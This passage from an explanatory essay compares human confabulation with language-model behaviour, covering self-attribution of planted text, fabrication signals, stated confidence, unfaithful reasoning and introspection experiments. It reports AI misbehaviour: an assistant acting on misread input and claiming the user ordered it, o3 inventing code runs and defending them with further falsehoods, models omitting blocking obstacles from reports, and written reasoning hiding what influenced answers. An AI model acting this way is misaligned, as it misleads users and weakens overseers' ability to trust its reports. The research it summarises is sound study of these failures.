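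Lindsey then changed the activations from before the planted word. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations as a model was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He added this pattern while the model was reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the planted word as intentional and invented a reason for it. In the "bread" example, it gave an explanation, called it strange and backed away from it. The invented reason resembles Henry's secondary confabulation about adopting his children.

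Lindsey repeated the test with 50 combinations of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone could not explain the result. Adding the right pattern after the planted word did not have that effect either. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the older models.

This looks like source monitoring as Johnson described it, in which people judge where a memory came from by its features, not by a label. The model's answer depended on whether its earlier activations fitted the word "bread". The word appeared in the model's turn, after the same marker, whether or not Lindsey had changed the activations, so a model that relied on the marker would have claimed the word in both cases. People use similar evidence when they decide they can't have said something because they would have remembered saying it.

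The experiment doesn't establish exactly what the model compares. The model may consult something like a stored intention to say "bread", or it may use the altered activations to recompute what it would probably have said. Lindsey describes these as two ends of a range. He also used few versions of the prompt, and a model never encounters inserted patterns like these in ordinary use.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) swapped activations between real prompts to avoid artificial patterns. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer for it with "Haggis is". The model also had to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. In five subject areas, it gave a probability between 56% and 99% that someone else had.

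After the model finished its answer, the researchers replaced the cache entries for the user's request with entries from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four of the areas and to 16% in the fifth. They could also make the model disown answers it had chosen freely. Since the swap worked after the answer was complete, the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on its answer.

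G. and Lindsey suggest that the model compares the answer with a topic it had already chosen. But the swap changed the model's record of the request as well as any plan based on it, so the model could instead be comparing the answer with what the user seemed to want.

The same study found another sign of self-recognition. When five models read answers to the same 20 questions, each predicted what came next more confidently in its own answers than in those of the other models. These predictions depend partly on how surprising the preceding words are. Changing only the part of the activations that tracks surprise did not affect Llama's judgement about whether someone else had begun its answer. A model can therefore process its own text differently from other text without using that difference when asked who wrote it.

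In Lindsay and Johnson's experiment with the office picture, people similarly used what they knew about the source only when asked about it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that most models almost never remarked on a replaced reply when they only had to continue the conversation.

When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether the text was its own, it disowned between 9% and 35% of planted text that contradicted its usual preferences, such as preferring independent video games to blockbusters. It never disowned its genuine answers in that test. It often returned to its usual preference while still accepting the planted text as its own, so a model that reverses its position has not necessarily recognised that someone else wrote the earlier text.

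Wang and colleagues also found that models judge who wrote a passage by its style as well as its role label. Some also seemed to use success as a clue. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful work. Models, like people, can therefore mistake someone else's work for their own or fail to recognise work they produced.

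### Who-said-what errors in everyday use

Users have reported similar confusions outside the laboratory. In *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), a programmer describes how Claude treated his typing errors as intentional, deployed the work anyway and then insisted that he had given the instruction. Another user reported that Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (the H100 is an AI chip) and attributed the order to the user. In a third case, Claude treated its own question about whether to commit its progress as approval.

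Dwyer first suspected the harness, the software that passes messages between the user, the model and its tools. If the harness labelled some of Claude's internal reasoning as a user message, Claude would be reading the label correctly when it said that the user had written that text. The harness would then have caused the source error, and better source monitoring in the usual sense might not help.

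Readers later questioned this explanation because they had seen similar mistakes with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. Some noticed that the errors tended to happen as a conversation neared the context window limit. The model may lose track of earlier turns at that point, but the surrounding software also has more chances to fail in a long conversation. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the exact text the model received, including the turn markers, which screenshots of the finished conversation don't show.

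The reports also don't show how often such errors occur, because people are most likely to notice and share cases where a model gives itself permission to do something harmful.

### Knowing who said it and deciding whom to believe

A model can attribute two statements correctly and still give one speaker too much weight. Pan, Fan and colleagues call this user-assistant bias in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*. A model becomes overly agreeable if it relies too heavily on the user's statements, and stubborn if it relies too heavily on its own.

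Researchers tested 26 commercial and 26 open models on conversations of several turns. The commercial models favoured the user to varying degrees. Open models trained to follow instructions had a marked bias towards the user, while those trained to reason step by step had a weak one. In the researchers' own experiments, training on human preferences increased the bias and training on written-out reasoning reduced it. Further training could move the bias in either direction.

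This bias can look like a source error. Suppose a model says a train leaves at ten, the user then says nine, and the model later gives nine as the departure time. The model may have failed to retrieve its own earlier statement, or it may have retrieved both and favored the user's. Asking for the departure time cannot distinguish these cases, but asking which speaker gave which time could.

The two problems could also make each other worse. A model that favours the user would give extra weight to its own guess if it mistook that guess for something the user had said.

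## Does a model register that it is making something up?

A model that correctly identifies an answer as its own may still fail to distinguish recalling it from making it up. Fabrication could then have three causes. The model's activations might contain no sign that it is guessing, or they might contain a sign that has no effect on the answer. The sign might also influence some of the model's behaviour without making it express doubt to the user.

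In Johnson's account of human memory, a person may lack evidence about a memory's source or fail to consult it. A model that registers its uncertainty but leaves it out of its answers is more like the bluffing student to whom Kalai and colleagues compare it. In experiments, models usually register that a name is unfamiliar before they write anything. They are much worse at registering that they lack a particular fact about a familiar name, and their stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they know the name or the fact.

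### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for a difference between names the model knew and names it didn't. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and the researchers left out the names in between. They then gave each feature a score:

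s = f(known) − f(unknown)

Here f is the share of known or unknown names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. The researchers chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of name, to avoid features that worked only for films or only for cities. They then reversed the subtraction to find a feature for unknown names. The known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

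These features affect whether the model answers. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every time, and it also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it made the model invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

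The autoencoders were trained on Gemma before its chat training, so the model already distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names when it only continued documents. Post-training seems to have connected that distinction to declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-name feature weakens the retrieval of facts about a name in later parts of the network.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

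A later analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, suggests what determines whether the model answers or declines. In a conversation with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for familiar names and topics suppress this group, allowing the model to answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of such a person. When researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it named a sport, apparently at random. When the question was about Michael Jordan, those features were active without intervention, and the model answered "Basketball".

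This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not available. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by a less famous researcher.

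This is only part of the mechanism. The researchers had to make changes much larger than normal activations, and activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan.

People can make a similar mistake. A "feeling of knowing" is the sense that one would recognise an answer one can't produce. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this feeling, when it comes before any attempt to recall, as a judgement of how familiar the question is. Someone who recognises Karpathy's name may feel sure they can name one of his papers until they try. They can then say "I thought I knew", whereas Claude went on to give the most plausible title. In confabulating patients, the feeling of rightness comes later, with a memory that has already come back, but Claude's "known answer" features can suppress refusal before there is any answer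 to check.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activations were in a few neurons just before the model began its answer.

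This measure distinguished famous from invented names almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. Like the type 2 AUC, AUROC is a probability, in this case that a randomly chosen famous name gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one, and 0.5 is chance. The measure distinguished famous from obscure real names just as well, so it was not only detecting odd made-up strings.

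When asked five times who each of the 42 famous athletes was, the smallest model answered fully correctly all five times for none of them, and the largest did so for 19. A more lenient standard raised these numbers to 6 and 33. The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly but then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The smallest model could therefore tell a famous name from an invented one even though it could give very little accurate information about the person.

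The models also barely used the distinction in their answers. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, but only two answers were refusals and one was hedged. The request to answer in one sentence may have discouraged caveats, though a model could still have said in one sentence that it didn't know the person.

### Steering towards and away from fabrication

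When asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", an invented condition, Llama 3 8B lists headaches, facial pain and numbness. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) looked for a direction in the model's activations associated with such answers. They wrote questions about real and invented things in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and medical conditions, and compared the activations just before the first word of the answer.

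A classifier trained only on questions about celebrities distinguished real things from invented ones in the other seven categories with 91.5% to 99% accuracy. One trained only on the medical questions performed at or near chance in all the others. The classifiers identified questions about invented things, but the model sometimes answers such questions by admitting that it doesn't know. Their accuracy is therefore better evidence that the model registers an unknown name than that it registers making something up.

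The steering experiment tested fabrication more directly. The researchers added or subtracted the direction from the celebrity questions while the model answered the other questions. Steering away from fabrication made the model answer more often that it didn't know, and in the example above it replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional. Moderate steering left most answers about real things intact, but strong steering made the model answer that it didn't know about real things too, and sometimes produced incoherent text. Ardoin and colleagues found similar results in three other models. They suggest that what looks like a single confabulation direction could combine several things, such as an unknown topic and a creative style.

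In a newer model, the detection result has held up better than the steering result. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated Ferrando and colleagues' search on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason. The best feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, not reliably different from an ordinary probe's 0.887. But steering with this feature did not improve the model's decisions about when to decline.

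Switching off 200 features at once had a far larger effect than switching off 200 random ones, but Vicentino had Claude check the answers and found that the model was fabricating more. For known names, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to 0%. An intervention can therefore change how often a model declines to answer without making it any better at detecting when it lacks the facts. The low starting accuracy also suggests that the model recognised many of these names without having facts about them.

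### Asking the same question ten times

Another way to detect a guess is to ask again. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues sample several answers to a question and measure how much their meanings vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. With pₖ as the share of answers in group k, the simplest version of the measure is:

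H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year a bridge opened. Five answers mean 1932, three mean 1936 and two mean 1930:

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats

H is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. DeepSeek's three different dates for Kalai's birthday give an H of 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers.

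Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated over exact wordings scored 0.691, and the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true scored 0.698.

The method can group answers incorrectly. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, it counted two meanings and gave a false alarm. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) object that strict groups also depend on the order in which the software compares the answers. Their alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and they report more stable estimates when there are few samples.

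A more basic limitation is that semantic entropy is zero when a model repeats the same error in every sample. If Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with the ImageNet paper in all ten samples, semantic entropy would not flag the error. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation.

Semantic entropy is also measured from outside the model. It describes the answers the model would give on other occasions, which the model doesn't have access to when it gives one. A single run does seem to contain some of the same information, because Brzezinka cites a method that trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from activations.

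In the Polish models, semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between answers, was worse than activations before the answer at separating famous from invented athletes; its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.83. It was better than the activations at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes, where its AUROC reached 0.87. The activations mainly reflected whether the model recognised the name, while semantic entropy reflected whether it had a stable fact to give.

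### What a model's stated confidence tracks

Users can't see activations and rarely ask a question ten times, but they can ask the model to rate its confidence in an answer. When a well-calibrated model gives a rating of 70%, its answer is right about 70% of the time. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher ratings than wrong ones. A model that rates every answer 70% and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help users identify its mistakes.

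*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters rate their confidence close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Probes on the same questions can distinguish right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. The paper calls this a readout failure, because the information exists in the model but does not reach the stated rating. It also cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that activations represent calibration and stated confidence along perpendicular directions, so a change in one need not affect the other.

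Larger models' ratings carry more information, but partly about something other than accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models a question and then asked how confident they were. Later the models saw their answer again and had to decide whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". They had not known that this choice was coming. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated:

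gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means that confidence is a better predictor of what the model will do than of whether it is right. For ratings in words such as "almost certain", the gap was between +0.05 and +0.26 across four models and two question sets. For the calibration-adjusted probability the model assigned to its chosen option, the gap was between −0.06 and +0.14, and mostly close to zero. This probability was also better at identifying right answers, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ratings in words. On one question set, Gemma 4 31B gave 100 as its numerical confidence more than 98% of the time.

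A gap could arise without any such difference in meaning if a model estimated its accuracy poorly and then used that estimate to decide. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the answer probabilities could predict. What remained still predicted the later decision but was almost useless for predicting correctness. If the answer probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about being right, as this argument assumes, a rating of 90% partly means that the model will stand by its answer.

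*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), however, reports that a model's confidence forms while it is answering, before it has any indication that someone will ask for a rating. The model later retrieves this confidence from stored activations, much as the models in Afendulev and colleagues' experiments retrieved a trace of their source. The stored signal also contains information that the answer's token probabilities do not. So even an inaccurate rating can reflect a signal that was present when the model answered.

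### Declining when uncertain

Models can act on their uncertainty if the instructions give them a clear way to do so. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. They then added a fifth option for declining, warned that some questions might have no correct answer and said it was better to be safe. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. It was more likely to decline when its probability for its original answer had been low, and it was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. Question difficulty added little to confidence as a predictor of whether it would decline.

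Abstaining removed more right answers than wrong ones. Wrong answers fell from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, while right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only to 69.1%. The signal it was using was related to accuracy but did not identify its errors well.

To test whether low confidence causes a model to decline to answer, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B with the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The model declined 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers had measured confidence relative to the option of declining, so this difference may also include some readiness to decline. But most of the effect came through changes in the probability the model gave to the real answer options.

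Whether models use such a signal depends heavily on the request. Given the same invitation to decline, Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the time. When the researchers instead told models to decline if their confidence was below a stated level, Gemma 3 declined less than 5% of the time until that level reached 80%. They then tried 20 rewordings, and 13 of them led Gemma to decline more than 80% of the time at the highest level.

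Open models often express no doubt in ordinary answers. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) measured how often models hedged when asked for facts they didn't have. On English questions, Qwen3.6 hedged 21.4% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B 9.6%, Llama 3.1 5.0% and two Gemma 4 models 0.1%. On Arabic questions, Qwen3.6 hedged 70.1% of the time and Llama 3.1 51.5%. The missing facts may not have been equally obscure in the two languages. Still, Llama 3.1's tenfold difference between languages suggests that hedging depends on more than whether the model has the fact.

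### How an earlier answer affects confidence

A model's earlier answers can affect its later confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. In a second turn, the model received advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and could change its answer. The researchers showed the model its first answer in some runs and replaced it with "xx" in others.

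Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence, although the answer gave it no new evidence. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people. A model can therefore become more confident in a fabrication simply because it appears in the conversation.

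The models also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends option A. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in B should fall to:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%

It should therefore keep its answer. By this standard, the models gave too much weight to opposing advice, and much more than they gave to advice that agreed with them. A chatbot may thus defend an invented answer when a user only asks whether it is sure, but drop a correct one when the user objects. Its change in confidence would not reliably indicate in either case whether it had recalled the answer or guessed.

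### How often current models fabricate and decline

Accuracy alone can't show how often a model makes things up. *The Character of Confabulation* points out that a model that refuses two-thirds of questions has the same accuracy as one that confidently fabricates two-thirds of its answers.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalize declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. On the company's more recent leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

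Much of this improvement could come from knowing more. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right, so a score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 10%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time.

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra are much lower. Fortune (2026) compared archived versions of the model's launch announcement from September 2026. The first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and one from three hours later gave 2%. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. The rates changed without any change to the models, so they depend a good deal on the method of measurement. They also can't be compared directly with results from AA-Omniscience, whose questions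 were chosen to be difficult.

### Is the signal missing, unused or unvoiced?

A missing signal is the least likely explanation for why models make up descriptions for invented names. The Polish models distinguished such names almost perfectly but described them anyway, so the signal was present but unused. The intervention in Gemma 2 shows that the same kind of signal can make a model decline to answer when training has connected the signal to declining.

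The Karpathy error is different because the available signal was misleading. The features responded to the name, not to whether the model could recall a paper. This comes closest to a source-monitoring error in Johnson's sense, because the signal is usually helpful. The resemblance is only partial, since the error was about whether Claude had an answer, while source monitoring concerns where an answer came from.

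A model can also give a wrong answer when it has learned the right one, just as patients' false stories do not always fill a gap in memory. Xia and colleagues gave six open models definitions and asked for the words. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times in a row to a definition of "unilateralism", though it picked the right word from four options every time. When told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 further attempts. Of the English words that the models had failed to produce in 21 attempts, they produced 11.2% when they simply tried again, 61.6% when given the correct first letter, and 4.8% when given a wrong one.

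Before trying to name a word, the models rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could recognise it. These ratings were about as good as chance at predicting whether they would name it. When the models were asked the same thing as a yes/no question, the probability they gave to "Yes" did predict success, as did a probe on the activations. Some information about success was therefore available before the answer but missing from the confidence ratings the models stated.

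The models could also report that a word was on the tip of their tongue. In a wider comparison of 14 models, Gemma 3 27B reported this for 4 English words and Mistral 7B for 1,468. The number of words they recognised but couldn't produce varied by no more than a factor of four across the models, so the differences in reports mostly reflected how readily each model family makes them.

An accurate probe still may not measure anything about the model itself. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a model's activations showed when it was working from corrupted input, but its stated confidence depended on whether the output looked plausible. The paper warns that detecting such a state is not enough to predict what the model will do.

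Xia and colleagues predicted a model's failures better from how often the other five models failed on the same word than from any probe. A probe might therefore detect only that a word is difficult, much as a person can guess that most people won't know the capital of Burkina Faso without checking whether they know it themselves. A signal that predicts a model's failures on words that similar models get right would be better evidence of self-monitoring.

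## Are a model's accounts of its own reasoning and actions confabulated?

Users often ask a model how it worked something out, or whether it ran the tests before saying a program was finished. The model can have the right answer and still give a false account of how it got there. Healthy people with intact memory do this too.

### People who invent reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. Shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

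In another of their experiments, people memorised word pairs and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. The researchers expected the pair "ocean–moon" to bring Tide to mind. Across all eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. People who named Tide explained their answer by saying that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

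Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choices and instead apply a general theory of why someone would make such a choice. Outsiders, who have only the theory, tend to guess much the same reasons. The theory is sometimes right, because the real cause is sometimes the obvious one. A correct explanation therefore doesn't show that the person observed the cause.

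Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found a more extreme case in P.S., a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between his brain's two hemispheres to treat epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. When he pointed to matching pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a shovel. Asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere, which gave this answer, had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga called the process that produces such explanations "the interpreter".

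Healthy people will even explain choices they didn't make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and the researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. The explanations for swapped faces were about as specific and confident as those for real choices.

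These inventions differ from the false memories of confabulating patients. The shoppers remembered which stockings they had picked, but they had never been aware of what caused their choice, so they had no memory of the cause to misplace. If they made a source error, they mistook an inference they had just made for knowledge of their earlier thinking, much as listeners mistook their inference about the burning document for part of a sentence. Choice blindness has elements of both kinds of error, because participants first accepted a false claim about what they had chosen and then gave reasons for that choice.

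### How Claude explained a sum

The study that traced the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel pathways. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using a memorised result that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign that it had carried anything. The description is partly right, because one pathway combines the 6 and the 9, but anyone who saw only the question and the answer would probably have given the same explanation.

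Claude learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Its training text contains many people describing how they carry the one, so it can produce that description without any access to its own computation. The circuits that do the adding developed because they helped it predict the right number, which did not require Claude to be able to describe them. Claude also had no written working to reread in the conversation, because it had answered in a single word.

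### Written reasoning and hidden influences

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the model's context. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning matched its computation on some problems but not others. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it took the root of 64 and adjusted the result, as it wrote. When asked for the cosine of 23423, which it could not calculate, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another version of the problem, the user said they had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, Claude changed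 the supposed calculation to match. The method for tracing these steps misses some of the model's computation, so Claude may have done more than guess at the cosine when it claimed to use a calculator.

Researchers can test faithfulness without access to a model's activations by adding something to the prompt that influences its answer and checking whether its stated reasoning mentions that influence. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A, and the models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern. Like the shoppers, the models were influenced by position but explained their choices by citing the merits of what they chose.

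Reasoning models did better, but their reasoning still usually left out what had influenced their answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

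These tests use hints that a model can follow without writing anything down. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2025 that models almost always revealed a hint if they had to work through several steps in writing to use it. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model did a long calculation than of whether a hint influenced its choice among four options. Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that model's written reasoning substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

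### Claims about actions that never happened

Models can also give false accounts of their actions. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without giving it any tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, in one case on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When a user asked for a large random prime number, o3 supplied one that was not prime and claimed to have tested it. When challenged, it defended this claim with another false one, as Henry did when he said his children were adopted. It blamed a copying mistake and said it could no longer recover the real prime because it had closed the program.

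Some of these claims would not obviously benefit a deceiver. One user gave o3 some documents, which it read in 36 seconds, and it talked as though reading them had taken a whole weekend. The user pointed out that the claim made the model look worse but could easily have been true of a person given the same task. That suggests o3 was filling in details typical of a human worker, much as Claude described the usual way of adding.

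Transluce suggested another cause, which is closer to amnesia. The software deleted o3's written reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer, the reasoning was no longer in its context. o3 could have said that it no longer had access to that reasoning, but training that rewards correct answers gives a model little practice in saying so, and the user asks as if the model remembers.

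OpenAI reported large improvements over o3 when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. In one test, it removed the images from questions about charts. The older model gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In a sample of real conversations, OpenAI classified 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 with reasoning.

### Invention and omission

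A model can also mislead without inventing anything. Suppose it has to combine five spreadsheets, can't find one, and reports that it has combined the spreadsheets it was given. The user will probably assume that all five are included.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that, in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

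Confabulation is a poor description of such omissions. A patient who confabulates adds something false, usually because the true memory is missing or out of place. The Codex instructions are general and don't specify which file is missing, so their effect suggests that the models could often have reported the obstacle. If so, the failure lies in how the model selects what to report, and better source monitoring would not correct it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) addresses the same problem by training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts.

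The Chen experiment is harder to classify. Reasoning that never mentions the hint omits the real cause of the answer. If it also gives other grounds, these may be an invented cause, or the model may have partly relied on them. To find out, researchers would have to change the stated grounds and see whether the answer changed.

### What would count as introspection?

A self-report can be true for reasons that have nothing to do with self-observation. Lindsey therefore proposed four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness, meaning that a model really describes its own internal state:

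1. The description must be accurate. Claude's account of carrying the one fails here.
2. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
3. The connection must be internal. A model that reads its own strange replies and concludes that something is wrong with it is doing what any reader could do.
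4. The model must represent the fact that it is in a certain state before it reports it. If stimulation gives a model an urge to say "love", it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having recognised anything about itself.

To test these criteria, Lindsey used the same kind of activation pattern as in the experiment with the planted word "bread". This time he told the model he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. After he injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

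A trial counted as a success only if the model noticed the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", so its successes weren't simply due to a general bias toward "yes".

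Most trials failed, however. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Detection also depended on telling the model about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

The successful reports may also contain inventions. Opus 4.1 described the injected capitals as "overly intense", but the experiment could verify only that the model had noticed something and identified it correctly. The experiment also did not directly demonstrate the fourth criterion. It gave indirect evidence that the model represents something about its own state, because answering "yes" seems to require more than an urge to say the injected word.

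### Noticing something without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and neither reported an injection when there was none.

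When Qwen guessed a specific concept incorrectly, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. If the models had had a vague impression of the injected concept, their mistakes should have resembled it, as people's memory errors often resemble what they saw.

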